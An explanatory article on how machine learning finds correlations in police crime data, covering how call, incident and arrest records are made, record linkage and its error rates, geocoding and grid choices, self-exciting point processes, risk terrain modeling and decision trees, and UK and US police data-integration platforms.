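# How machine learning finds correlations across crime datasets, and why the results are hard to verify

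## Crime data, correlations and what it means to verify one

Police forces hold large files of emergency calls, crime reports and arrests, and analysts have long searched them for patterns, such as a run of break-ins on one street or the same way of forcing windows in different parts of town. Machine learning automates much of that search. A program adjusts a formula, called a model, until it fits many past examples, and the police then apply the model to new cases. The inputs often include data on buildings, weather and the movement of crowds as well as police files.

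The models produce flags, outputs that single out something for attention. Some models flag places and times, such as a particular block next Friday night. Some flag pairs of crimes that the same person may have committed. Others flag people or vehicles, such as a car whose trips look like a courier's. Every flag is based on a correlation between records, and police have to decide how far to trust it, which is hard without knowing how the records were created.

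### One burglary, three records

Suppose a San Francisco resident returns from a two-week vacation to find the back window broken and a laptop gone, and calls 911. A call taker at the city's Department of Emergency Management opens a record during the call. DataSF's *Law Enforcement Dispatched Calls for Service* (2021), a guide from the city's open-data program, describes what the record contains. The call taker marks the call as a police matter and picks a code, here 459 for burglary. The dispatch software uses the code to set a priority, which staff can change. Code 459 covers a burglar who is still in the house (priority A), one who has just fled (B), and a break-in that the owner discovers after a vacation (C). A model that uses the code without the priority treats all three as the same event. The record also shows when the call came in, when a dispatcher sent a unit, when the first officer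 arrived and when the last one left, but not when the break-in happened.

Callers' mistakes stay in the call records. If someone reports gunshots, the call taker logs gunshots, though the noise may have been fireworks. The City of San Antonio warns users of its call data that a call dispatched as a robbery remains listed as a robbery even if the officer finds a burglary. Several people may also report the same event. San Francisco's call takers merge the duplicates they notice, but two calls at the same moment can produce two rows, and "there is no later cleaning or validating of the data", according to DataSF. DataSF tells users not to use the San Francisco call data to count crimes or arrests.

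Next, the officer who visits the house usually writes the crime report. Victims can file some reports online, but those have no call number linking them to a dispatch. According to DataSF's *SFPD Incident Report*, a sergeant or lieutenant approves the report, and after that nobody can change it. Later news, such as an arrest, goes into a supplemental report. Anyone preparing the data for a model will therefore count the burglary twice if they count both initial and supplemental reports. The initial report will also still show the case as open, even if police caught the burglar a week later.

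Most American agencies also send details of each crime to a national file at the FBI. Under the FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025), a burglary entry should include the date and hour, the type of premises, whether the burglar used force to get in, and the kind and value of the property taken. If nobody saw the offender, the agency enters "unknown" and leaves age, sex and race blank. Some definitions are unexpected. "Forced" entry includes cases where the burglar used a passkey, or hid inside a building and then left. The date is the start of the period in which the crime occurred, so a break-in at some unknown point in a two-week absence can be recorded under the first day.

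The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) counts 580,454 burglary incidents in the national file and groups them into four time bands, with a peak between noon and 6 p.m. The bands add up to about 25,000 fewer incidents than the total, presumably because those burglaries have no recorded hour.

Outside researchers often work from a public copy that is less complete than the police's own. San Francisco removes everything that identifies a person, moves each incident to a nearby intersection, and withholds reports that involve juveniles or that police have marked confidential. In 2020 there were 7,414 confidential reports, 5.8% of the year's total, and about half concerned domestic violence. Neither copy includes burglaries that nobody reported. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), which draws on a national survey of households,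 estimates that 41% of burglaries and trespasses were reported to police. The files therefore contain only recorded crime, meaning crime that someone reported or police found, and that someone then wrote down.

When police arrest someone, the arresting agency records the date, the offense, and the person's age, sex, race and ethnicity. Most burglaries produce no such record because nobody is arrested. By the FBI's count, police cleared 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, including cases closed without an arrest because, for example, the suspect had died. The rate for burglary alone may differ. The offense in an arrest record can also differ from the crime the arrest clears. In one of the FBI's examples, officers arrest a man for drunk driving and discover that he is wanted for a robbery committed four months earlier. The arrest goes into the robbery's file under the code for drunk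 driving. The entry doesn't show whether a court later convicted him.

### Data about the surroundings

Police records describe the event but include little about the street where it happened. Researchers fill that gap with environmental data. Planning and tax offices record each plot's land use, such as houses, shops or a warehouse. Licensing boards keep lists of bars, public works departments keep inventories of streetlights, and weather stations log hourly temperature and rain. Census figures add the age, income and number of residents. More recently, companies that collect location signals from phone apps have offered hourly counts of the devices in an area.

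Little of this data was collected to study crime, which limits its usefulness. A liquor license shows that a bar is allowed to open, but not whether anyone was there on a given night. A streetlight listed in the inventory may have been out for months. The census counts people where they live, so it is a poor guide to a downtown block with fifty residents and five thousand afternoon visitors. Phone counts are better for such a block, but they cover only people who carry a phone with the right apps on it. An analyst must also match all these figures to the right crimes, which introduces further errors.

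### Correlation and cause

Two things are correlated if knowing one improves a guess about the other. The usual measure for two quantities is Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if the line falls, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend.

Suppose blocks with a bar have twice as many recorded burglaries as blocks without one. Bars may attract burglars, or they may open on commercial streets, where shops are empty at night and burglars would come anyway. Bar staff may also notice broken windows and report them, which would raise the number of recorded burglaries without changing the number that occur. Causation can also run the other way. If a city installs its brightest lights on the streets with the most crime, brighter streets will have more crime even though the lights didn't cause it. In a small enough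 sample, the whole pattern may be due to chance.

How much the cause matters depends on how the correlation will be used. A police commander deciding where to send a patrol tonight can use the correlation between bars and crime without knowing its cause, as long as it continues to hold. A council that wants to close the bars needs to know whether they cause the crime. A correlation is also less reliable when its cause is unknown, because nobody can tell which change in the neighborhood would end it.

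### How a model learns

For example, a model that flags places and times is trained on a long table with one row for every block in every week. Most columns hold features, which are the model's inputs, such as burglaries on the block last month, distance to the nearest bar, and average temperature. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict, which here is whether police recorded a burglary on that block the following week.

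In a common form of training, the formula starts with arbitrary weights on the features. The program computes a score for each row, compares it with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. If distance to a bar helps predict the label, its weight grows, whether the relationship is causal or only a correlation.

A flexible model can fit its training records almost perfectly by picking up chance patterns in them, and then fail on new records. Developers guard against this with a held-out test, in which they set some records aside before training and score the finished model on them. With crime data, the held-out records should be later than the training records, because police would use the model on data from after its training period. A model trained on 2023 and 2024, for example, should be tested on 2025. A random split could inflate the score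 by putting Tuesday's burglary in the training set and one by the same burglar on the same street on Wednesday in the test set. The features should also include only information that police had on the day. If they include details from a later supplemental report, the model will do well in the test by using information that no officer had at the time.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a model scores 10,000 cases, each covering one block for one week, and 100 of them are true cases, meaning that a burglary took place. The base rate, the share of all cases that are true cases, is 1%. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of cases without a burglary that it leaves unflagged, is also 90%.

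| | Burglary | No burglary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

An officer who receives a flag cares about a different number, the share of flags that are right. This is the precision, and here it is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Eleven flags in twelve are wrong, although both of the headline figures are 90%. The reason is that the model's 10% error on burglary-free cases applies to 9,900 of them, while its 90% success applies to only 100. In general,

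precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

With the same model and a base rate of 10%, precision would be 50%. Raising specificity to 99% at the original base rate would bring precision to about 48%. The percentage of correct answers is not useful here because this model gets 90% of cases right, while a model that never flagged anything would get 99%.

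Base rates are especially low for pairs of crimes. A file of 1,000 burglaries contains 499,500 possible pairs. If 100 burglars committed ten each, 4,500 of those pairs are true links, a base rate of 0.9%. If the file grows to 10,000 burglaries, committed by 1,000 burglars at ten each, the base rate drops to 0.09%. A far larger proportion of the pairs a model flags will then be wrong, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

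Most models produce a score, and someone chooses the cutoff above which a case is flagged. A lower cutoff catches more true cases but adds more wrong flags. To compare models without fixing a cutoff, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC takes no account of the base rate, so it can look excellent even when precision is low. The model in the table has a precision of 8.3%, but its AUC would be 0.90 if its only outputs were flag and no flag, and ties counted as half.

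### Three checks

Before police used machine learning, they marked reported crimes with pins on wall maps, and from the 1980s they also used computer maps that shaded the "hot spots" where reports clustered. Analysts could easily check either kind of map by pulling the reports behind a pin or shaded patch from the file and counting them.

To verify a model's flag in the same way, a person has to check whether the inputs were right. For the burglary above, this means finding out whether the recorded date is the day of the burglary or the first day of a vacation, whether the bar down the road is still open, and whether the call and the report concern the same house. The work is slow but requires no knowledge of the model.

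A second task is to retrace how the inputs produced the output. If the formula adds up five weighted features, anyone with a calculator can do this. If it combines thousands of features in layers, or if the company that sells it keeps it secret, the officer cannot reproduce the score. Retracing the calculation does not replace the first task, because a person can follow every step of a simple sum that used the wrong address.

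A held-out test partly shows whether a model's output matches the world, but it compares flags with records, so gaps in the records affect the result. It also gives only an average for the whole model. With a precision of 8.3%, the police can't tell whether tonight's flag is one of the 90 correct ones or one of the 990 false ones. For a flagged block, they can wait and see if a report comes in. For a flagged pair of burglaries, confirmation usually has to wait until someone solves both, and the police clear fewer than one property crime in five.

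## How records from separate systems are joined

To train a model on burglaries, an analyst needs a single table, but the data comes from systems that different agencies built for their own work. Dispatch centers number calls, police departments number reports and prisons number inmates, and a number from one system often can't be used to find the matching record in another. The analyst has to use names, dates and addresses to work out which records refer to the same person, place or event, which is called record linkage. The analyst then maps each event, assigns it to an area and a period, and handles missing values. Every step involves some guessing, and the finished table rarely shows where the guesses were made.

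### Matching people and events

Analysts first clean the records so that "O'Neill" and "ONEILL" count as the same name. Britain's Ministry of Justice uses a program called Splink to link records of the same person across courts, prisons and probation, and its *Splink Master Record* lists the cleaning steps. Staff convert text to capitals, standardize punctuation, remove invalid postcodes and put every birth date in one format. These steps can't correct a birth date that a suspect made up.

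The simplest matching rule links two records only if the name and birth date are identical. It misses anyone who is Mike in one file and Michael in another. The standard alternative is probabilistic linkage, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized in 1969. Their method gives each field two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people change their names. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. For sex, *u* is about 0.5. For birth date it is about 0.0001, according to the Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, because a population whose ages span 30 years has roughly 10,000 possible birth dates.

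Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, and each field that disagrees multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which normally lowers them.

Suppose an analyst has a man's arrest record and is looking for him in a court file of about a million people. Before any comparison, the odds that a particular court record is his are one in a million. One record has the same surname (*m* = 0.9, *u* = 0.01) and the same birth date (*m* = 0.95, *u* = 0.0001). The odds become

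(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) × (0.95 ÷ 0.0001) = (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 90 × 9,500 = 0.855.

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.855 give 0.855 ÷ 1.855, or 46%. The records probably belong to two different men, even though both fields agree, because the file is so large. A stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing both the surname and the birth date, so among a million strangers about one will. If the first name also matched, with the same *m* and *u* as the surname, the odds would rise to 77 and the probability to nearly 99%.

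The multiplication is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another. Twins break this assumption because they share a surname, a birth date and often an address, and the formula treats these as three separate coincidences. The values of *m* and *u* are also estimates, which Splink calculates from the records themselves, without any pairs already labelled as matches or non-matches. It alternates between estimating which pairs match and recalculating the two probabilities.

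The program then links every pair that scores above a chosen cutoff and groups the linked records, with one group per person. If record A matches B and B matches C, the program may assign A and C to the same person even though they look nothing alike, so a single wrong link can combine two people's histories.

Analysts can match events in a similar way, using place, time and type of crime, but this is harder in some respects. Two callers may give different addresses for the same burglary, while a shop burgled twice in one night may generate two reports that agree on almost everything.

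### Error rates in criminal justice records

Linkage errors are difficult to count because there is usually no list showing which records belong to the same person. Ministry of Justice staff judge samples of record pairs by hand, but the ministry doesn't treat their answers as the truth, since reviewers can't be sure either and can disagree with each other. The Fellegi-Sunter method can in theory estimate its own error rates, but doing so requires a very good statistical model of the data and has been "elusive" in practice, according to *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019).

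Fingerprints provide a better check. Gross and Mueller-Smith (2021), in *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, used court records from Harris County, Texas, and state prison records. Both files had fingerprint-based ID numbers and kept names and birth dates as clerks had originally entered them. The 1,317,063 people in the Harris County file appeared under 1,722,575 combinations of name and birth date.

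The researchers hid the fingerprint IDs from ten matching methods and compared the results. Most methods had a precision of 92% to 94%, so six to eight of every hundred links joined records of two different people. Sensitivity varied more, from 72% to 88%, so even the best method missed about one true match in eight. These figures exclude the easy cases, where names and birth dates are identical, so the error rate across a whole file would probably be lower.

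Some of the missed matches came from a shortcut that nearly all large projects need. Comparing every pair of records would have meant two trillion comparisons, so Gross and Mueller-Smith compared only the 17.6 million pairs that had something in common, such as a similar-sounding surname and the same birth date. This step alone discarded 4.8% of the true matches.

Human reviewers were too reluctant to declare a match, especially for women and Hispanic people, and relied too much on names and too little on birth dates. In *Rap Sheets in Criminological Research*, Geerken (1994) concluded that missed matches were a serious problem, particularly in fingerprint-based systems.

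Researchers often choose exact matching because it seems cautious. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2020), in *Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?*, tested that idea on records of charges in Oregon's courts. They built samples in which 10% to 40% of the true matches contained a discrepancy. Exact matching made almost no false links but missed every one of those pairs. A machine-learning method that had trained on known matches did much better:

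| Share of true matches with a discrepancy | Missed by exact matching | Missed by machine learning | False links by machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 14.7% | 0.2% |

Tahamont and colleagues also worked out what such errors do to a randomized experiment in which a link to an arrest file counts as an arrest:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of arrests missed − share of false arrests).

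If a job program cuts arrests by 10 percentage points and the two error rates add up to 30%, the study will find a cut of 7 points. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in both groups. Random assignment makes this likely, but the groups in ordinary police data aren't randomly assigned. If clerks misspell the names of one ethnic group more often, that group's histories will look shorter than they are, and a model may learn the difference as though it were real. *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research*, a review of 13 studies, found that linkage errors considerably affected the results in 11.

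When three files are joined two at a time, the matches can contradict each other. *A Generalized Fellegi-Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (2012) joined three sets of homicide records this way and misclassified 4.35% of the sets of three records on which it could reach a decision. For another 43 sets, the pairwise results were contradictory and gave no answer. A method that compared all three files at once resolved those 43 cases and agreed with hand matching in 32 of them.

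### How a wrong merge becomes a false feature

The two records with a 46% chance of belonging to the same man may in fact belong to two men, one with three arrests for burglary and the other with none. If the analyst links them, the table will have one row, with "previous burglary arrests: 3". A model that scores people will then score the man with no arrests as if he had three. If another feature counts known burglars living within half a mile, his street will get a higher score too. A held-out test is unlikely to reveal the mistake because the test records went through the same merge.

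The same kind of mistake could affect someone directly. In a pilot in Essex, Splink finds the police ID numbers of people on probation, and the probation service sends those numbers to the police each day to check for new arrests. A wrong match could attach a stranger's arrest to someone on probation who has not been arrested again. The ministry lets staff record a manual correction, but only after someone notices the error.

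### Placing addresses on a map

Geocoding turns an address into coordinates. A common method uses a street map that lists the range of house numbers on each stretch of road. The program places number 150 halfway along a stretch numbered 100 to 200, even if the house is near the corner. *Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems* (2025), a review of the field, cites errors of more than 200 meters for street geocoding. An error that size can place a burglary in the wrong neighborhood, or beside a bar that is actually two blocks away.

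Some addresses get no location because the street name is misspelled or the crime happened in a park. An analyst who drops these rows treats the crimes as if they never occurred. Ratcliffe, in *Geocoding crime and a first estimate of a minimum acceptable hit rate*, proposed locating at least 85% of crimes before mapping them. Even a high overall rate can hide a bias. *Reference data and geocoding quality* found that success varies with the type of crime, the quality of the address and the street map used, so the missing crimes are not a random sample.

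A study of car thefts in Los Angeles, *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026), shows how the accuracy of locations can remain uncertain even when nearly every record has one. The police file had almost no coordinates for 2001 or for 2018 to 2022. The researchers filled the gap with two geocoding services, which brought the share of thefts with locations to 97.9%. However, almost all the records they could use to measure the error came from other years, so they had to infer the accuracy for the years that depended on geocoding. They also checked whether any apparent shift in theft patterns coincided with the change in where the coordinates came from, which an analyst who received only the finished coordinates would not have known to do.

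### Grid cells and time windows

Most models need counts for areas, so analysts draw a grid over the map or use existing boundaries such as census tracts. Their choice can change the correlations. Imagine eight city blocks in two rows, with two bars, and one burglary on the block just east of each bar:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North row | bar | burglary | – | – |
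| South row | – | – | bar | burglary |

If the analyst counts by block, the correlation between bars and burglaries is −0.33, since no block has both. If the analyst merges the blocks into east-west pairs (A with B, C with D), every pair with a bar also has a burglary, and the correlation is 1. If the analyst instead merges each north block with the one south of it, every pair has either a bar or a burglary but not both, so the correlation is −1, even though the bars and burglaries are in the same places as before.

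Real maps have many more cells and rarely produce such extreme swings, but geographers know the problem well and call it the modifiable areal unit problem. *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference article from the university consortium UCGIS, distinguishes the effect of changing the size of the areas from the effect of redrawing their boundaries while keeping the same number of areas. Larger areas generally produce stronger correlations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Modifiable areal unit problem*. One reason is that local differences cancel out in the totals. The effects are even harder to predict when a model has several features, as *The MAUP Effect* explains in a study of segregation measures. An analyst can at least repeat the work with several grids and check whether the correlation persists.

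The time of a crime can also be uncertain. If a resident leaves at 8 a.m. and finds a broken window at 6 p.m., the burglary could have happened in any of the ten hours between. An analyst can assign the burglary to the start or midpoint of that period, or use aoristic analysis, which counts a tenth of a burglary in each hour. For a two-week vacation, each of the 336 hours gets about 0.3% of a burglary. This avoids false precision, but it assumes that burglars are equally likely to come at any hour. It also makes any real link with the weather look weaker, because it pairs the burglary with every hour of the vacation, rainy or dry. *A Bayesian aoristic logistic regression to model spatio-temporal crime risk* (2023) describes a model that includes the uncertainty about time, rather than resolving it beforehand.

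### Filled gaps and lost sources

Some cells in the table will still be empty. The analyst can drop those rows, insert an average, or estimate each missing value from other columns, but each method can distort the results. If software stores an unknown hour as zero, the data will show a false spike in burglaries at midnight. If an analyst estimates missing household incomes from house prices, the correlation between income and house prices will be partly a result of the estimation.

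By this stage, a single number may depend on a dozen decisions. "Previous burglary arrests: 3" could mean three entries in one police file, or two entries plus one from another county that has a 70% probability of belonging to the same man. To preserve this difference, the analyst has to keep extra columns that list the original record numbers and match probabilities and mark every estimated value. Otherwise, an officer who doubts the number cannot trace it to the original reports.

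Privacy rules can also make links harder to check. The ministry gives its researchers a table of links without names or birth dates, which protects the people in it but leaves the researchers unable to judge whether a link is right. Splink can show how much each field contributed to a match, but the ministry uses this feature mainly while designing its models and much less once the system is running.

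### Platforms that join police data

Police forces increasingly buy platforms that join records for them. Much of what these products do is search and display. An officer types a name or plate number and gets the matching records, perhaps on a map, and can open and read each one. Statistical inference produces something that no record contains, such as a score for how likely a person is to offend. But a page that gathers all the records about one person also depends on inference if the software matched them by probability.

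New York's Domain Awareness System does both. The police department developed it with Microsoft and announced it in 2012. By 2017 officers could use it to look up 54 million 911 calls, 15 million crime complaints, 12 million detectives' reports, 11 million arrests, 100 million summonses and two million warrants. It also held at least two billion license plate readings and showed live video from thousands of cameras. Officers can search the text records or look through video for a shirt of a certain color. The system can also alert them when a car keeps returning to the same place, and it includes Patternizr, a model that suggests which crimes may belong together. The police keep plate readings for at least five years but video for only 30 days, so an officer looking into a day two months ago may have a plate reading but no video to show who was driving.

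Peregrine Technologies sells a comparable service to smaller departments, many of them around San Francisco Bay. One of its founders used to work at Palantir, the American data company, and *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, 2026) describes the two businesses as similar, except that Peregrine's is aimed at cities rather than the federal government. The software connects databases that a department already has, such as dispatch calls and crime reports, so the databases included vary by city. Searching them together is not in itself a prediction. Critics quoted in the article fear a loss of privacy and more racial profiling.

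In 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker in Soham, England, murdered two ten-year-old girls. Police had earlier received allegations of sexual offenses against him, but failures in keeping and sharing that intelligence allowed him to get the job. In 2004 a public inquiry recommended a national intelligence system to join police records, and the Police National Database followed.

The National Police Chiefs' Council argues in *Bridging the gap between force data* (2026) that officers waste time searching separate systems and miss connections between them. It proposes a National Data Integration and Exploitation Service, which would open national datasets to officers in any force and let approved analytical tools "plug into" them. An official quoted in the document denies that the aim is to create a single national platform or collect more data.

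According to Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans*, plans that reporters uncovered in July 2026 include a "police data factory" that would pool the records of over 50 police and other enforcement bodies with those of government departments, including the interior and justice ministries. One aim is to integrate data attached to the ID number that every schoolchild has. The government and the police chiefs would not say whether this would give police data on all children. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that police are also developing AI tools with Palantir to analyze the contents of mobile phones.

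Nectar, an existing Palantir project, shows how the two uses can overlap. Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* cites documents in which Bedfordshire Police planned a "single, unified view" of data from nine forces, combining crime records with sources such as financial information to build profiles of individuals. The force's own assessment lists data on race, religion, sex life and political opinions, according to Amin (2026) in *Revealed*, and the profiles were to cover people "about to commit a criminal offence". No database records who is about to commit an offence, so that would have to be inferred. In Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*, a spokesperson responds that the pilot only surfaces information police already hold and that an officer or staff member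 checks everything. Palantir likewise says that Nectar only organizes its customers' data.

That reply addresses only the complaint that Nectar gathers new data. Joining old data can still reveal things that no single file did, and it can spread mistakes. A wrong birth date in one force's file does limited harm while only that force uses it, but in a national system it can lead officers anywhere in the country to attach the wrong history to the person in front of them. The national digital strategy of the NPCC and APCC, which represent police chiefs and elected police commissioners, lists "poor quality data that cannot be utilised" among forces' problems. Campaigners at Statewatch say that AI trained on such records will repeat the biases of past policing.

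The British pilots have had mixed results so far. Bedfordshire's spokesperson credits Nectar with saving a lot of time and finding people who needed protection. Amin reports that by September 2026, five East Midlands forces, out of twelve forces that had been using Nectar, had decided to stop after an "assessment of what it would deliver". They did not publish the details.

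## How models relate crime to places, times and surroundings

The simplest way to forecast crime is to count last year's recorded crimes on each block and flag the blocks with the most. This works fairly well because crime clusters in a small number of places and tends to stay there, and the result is easy to check. A model that also uses land use, weather or phone data adds the errors that come from joining those records, so it should either forecast better than the count or help explain why crime clusters where it does.

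### Self-exciting point processes

After a burglary, the risk of another rises for a while at the same house and at the houses around it, often because the same burglar comes back. Criminologists call these later crimes near repeats. Earthquakes and their aftershocks follow a similar pattern, which seismologists usually model as a self-exciting point process. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) applied this model to burglaries in Los Angeles.

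The only inputs are the times and places of earlier crimes. The output is a rate, the number of crimes to expect per day at a given place and time:

λ(t, x, y) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

Here λ is the rate at time t and map position (x, y), and μ is the background rate, which is the rate the place would have if nothing had happened there recently. The sum has one term for each earlier crime k, and the function g makes that term smaller as the crime gets older or farther away. For burglary, Mohler and colleagues also let the background rate of the whole area vary over time to allow for seasons and working hours.

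Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, used a simpler version with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It divides the map into squares 150 meters wide, and each crime raises the rate only in its own square:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tₖ))

In this version, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The company PredPol later sold forecasts based on this approach.

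In an invented example, one square has a background rate μ of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year. Each burglary triggers 0.2 more on average, and ω is 0.1, so the extra risk halves about every seven days. Burglaries occurred in the square two days ago and ten days ago.

| Source | Calculation | Burglaries per day |
|---|---|---|
| Background | | 0.020 |
| Burglary two days ago | 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2) | 0.016 |
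| Burglary ten days ago | 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−1) | 0.007 |
| Total | | 0.044 |

The rate is a little over twice the background rate of 0.02, so the chance of a burglary there in the next day is about 4%. If there are no more burglaries for a month, the rate will fall almost back to 0.02. The software used in the trials calculated this rate for every square each morning and put the 20 squares with the highest rates on a map for each shift.

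Police files don't record whether one burglary triggered another, so the program has to estimate this together with μ, θ and ω. It starts with a guess at the three numbers and uses them to divide each burglary among its possible sources. Suppose a third burglary happens in the square today. The background accounts for 0.020 of the 0.044, so the program counts the new burglary as 46% background, 37% triggered by the one two days ago and 17% triggered by the one ten days ago. After doing this for every burglary in the file, it recalculates the three numbers. The sum of the background shares divided by the number of days gives a new μ. The sum of the triggered shares divided by the number of burglaries gives a new θ, and the average delay between triggering and triggered crimes gives a new ω. The program repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

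The 2011 study fitted its model to 5,376 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley and classed 706 of them, or 13%, as triggered. About 63% of those were at the same house as the earlier burglary. Most of the rest were within 50 to 100 meters, and many followed within a day or two. Distinguishing triggered burglaries from the others could help police, since a street where one burglar is active for a week needs a different response from a street that has had a high burglary rate for years.

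The split between background and triggered crime depends on what the model leaves out. Two burglaries a week apart on the same street may be the work of one burglar, or both may have happened because the street has a dark alley behind it. If the background rate doesn't reflect the alley, the model will count some of the alley's effect as triggering. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) added features of places to the formula and tested it on crime in Pittsburgh. It found that the effects of places and of near repeats generally can't be separated unless one model includes both. Even then, the separation is incomplete if a relevant feature is missing from the data, which makes it "inherently difficult to interpret any spatio-temporal model", according to the paper.

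The forecasts are easier to judge than the explanation. For each day of 2005, Mohler and colleagues flagged the 10% of cells where the self-exciting model gave the highest rates, and those cells contained 660 of the year's 2,627 burglaries, or 25%. They compared this with a hot-spot map that had no background rate and used the previous eight weeks of burglaries, giving older ones less weight. Its flagged cells contained 547, or 21%. The map was most accurate when it used 39 weeks of burglaries, which made it close to a long-run count, but it still did somewhat worse than the self-exciting model. Much of the model's accuracy therefore seems to come from identifying places with persistent burglary, and near repeats add to that.

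An analyst can follow every step of this kind of model. Given the three fitted numbers and a list of dates, they can reproduce the score of any square with a pocket calculator. The fitting is harder to do by hand, but another analyst with the same file can repeat it. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes one of the slightly more complicated later versions, in which other types of crime also raise the rate, each with its own weight.

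### Risk terrain modeling

A team at Rutgers University developed risk terrain modeling to find out which kinds of places crime clusters around. The method's software scores every cell of a city by what is nearby. According to *Risk Terrain Modeling* (2015), an article about the software, the scores can identify places where crime is likely to emerge even if none has occurred there yet, which a count of past crimes can't do.

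*RTM Deep Learning Style*, a tutorial by the criminologist Wheeler, describes how analysts prepare the data. For each type of place, such as bars, subway stops or liquor stores, they measure either how far each cell is from the nearest one or how dense such places are around the cell. They then turn each measurement into a yes-or-no feature, such as "within 100 meters of a bar", and repeat this for several distances. For density, the answer is usually yes if the density around the cell is more than two standard deviations above the average.

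The software then fits a regression, a formula with one weight per feature, to the number of crimes in each cell. It adds a penalty for every weight that isn't zero, so most features drop out and only the most useful remain. Suppose two survive for robbery, and being within 500 feet of a bar multiplies the expected number by 3, while having many bus stops nearby multiplies it by 2. If a cell with neither expects 0.05 robberies a year, the model has only four possible outputs:

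| | Few bus stops | Many bus stops |
|---|---|---|
| No bar within 500 feet | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bar within 500 feet | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A police officer or a resident can read this table and check it on the street. But it's crude, as Wheeler (2020) points out in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas*. A cell 490 feet from a bar gets the same score as one right next to the bar, while a cell at 510 feet gets nothing, although real risk usually declines gradually with distance. Each weight also applies across the whole city, so the model treats all subway entrances alike, even though most are fairly safe and a few have a lot of crime.

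The standard method also doesn't estimate interactions, cases where one feature matters more in the presence of another, even though combinations are part of its appeal. Joel Caplan, a member of the Rutgers team, gave The Markup (2023) the example of five or six carjackings that all happened at gas stations near highway on-ramps and next to bus stops. The software would give such a gas station a high score because it combines the weights for all three features. But it would also score a gas station far from any highway as riskier for being a gas station, even if nobody had ever stolen a car there. And with only five or six cases, an analyst could probably find several other features that the locations happen to share.

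Studies of the method often report a predictive accuracy index, which is the share of crimes that fell in the flagged area divided by the share of the city that was flagged. If 30% of robberies occur in a flagged 10% of the city, the index is 3. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk terrain modelling (RTM)* lists results from 1.71 for auto theft to 41.04 for robbery. The index depends partly on how much of the city is flagged, so these results don't show that the method is 24 times better at robbery. The index can never exceed one divided by the flagged share, so a value of 41 is possible only if less than 2.5% of the city is flagged. In *From Data to Action*, a comparison of models in Newark, New Jersey, Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026) show that the index rises steeply as the flagged area shrinks, because the highest-ranked cells are the easiest to predict.

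A more useful test compares risk terrain modeling with a forecast based on past crime in the same city, with both methods flagging the same amount of land. In Dallas, Wheeler found that assuming robberies would recur where they had happened before was far more accurate than risk terrain modeling. Wheeler still sees some value in the modeling because it can suggest why a hot spot exists, and therefore ways to address it other than sending patrols.

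### Random forests and boosted trees

Interactions can be large. Suppose these are the true chances of a robbery in a cell over a year, and that the four groups of cells are the same size:

| | No bus stop nearby | Bus stop nearby |
|---|---|---|
| No bar nearby | 2% | 2% |
| Bar nearby | 3% | 12% |

Bus stops quadruple the risk where there is a bar and have no effect elsewhere. Risk terrain modeling uses only one multiplier for bus stops, which would fall between 1 and 4 and be wrong in both cases.

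A decision tree can get both rows right. The program that builds it tries every feature and every possible cutoff, and picks the single split that best separates cells with robberies from cells without. Here the best split is between cells with a bar nearby (7.5% on average) and cells without one (2%). The program then repeats the search within each group. Among cells with a bar, the best split is between those without a bus stop (3%) and those with one (12%). Among cells without a bar, splitting on bus stops gains nothing, so the program tries something else or stops. The finished tree contains a rule that a bar and a bus stop together mean high risk, although nobody specified that combination in advance.

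The tree can also split on the same feature more than once. Splits at 900, 400 and 150 feet from a bar approximate a gradual decline in steps. If the tree first splits on a map coordinate, it can give bars a strong effect downtown and none in the suburbs.

A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns, so analysts combine many. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random sample of the rows and chooses each split from a random selection of features, and the forest averages the trees' outputs. Boosted trees are built one after another, and each new tree is trained mainly to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. With either method, a person could in principle follow a single cell down every tree, reading a simple question at each step, but 500 trees would mean 500 paths, with rules that overlap and sometimes conflict.

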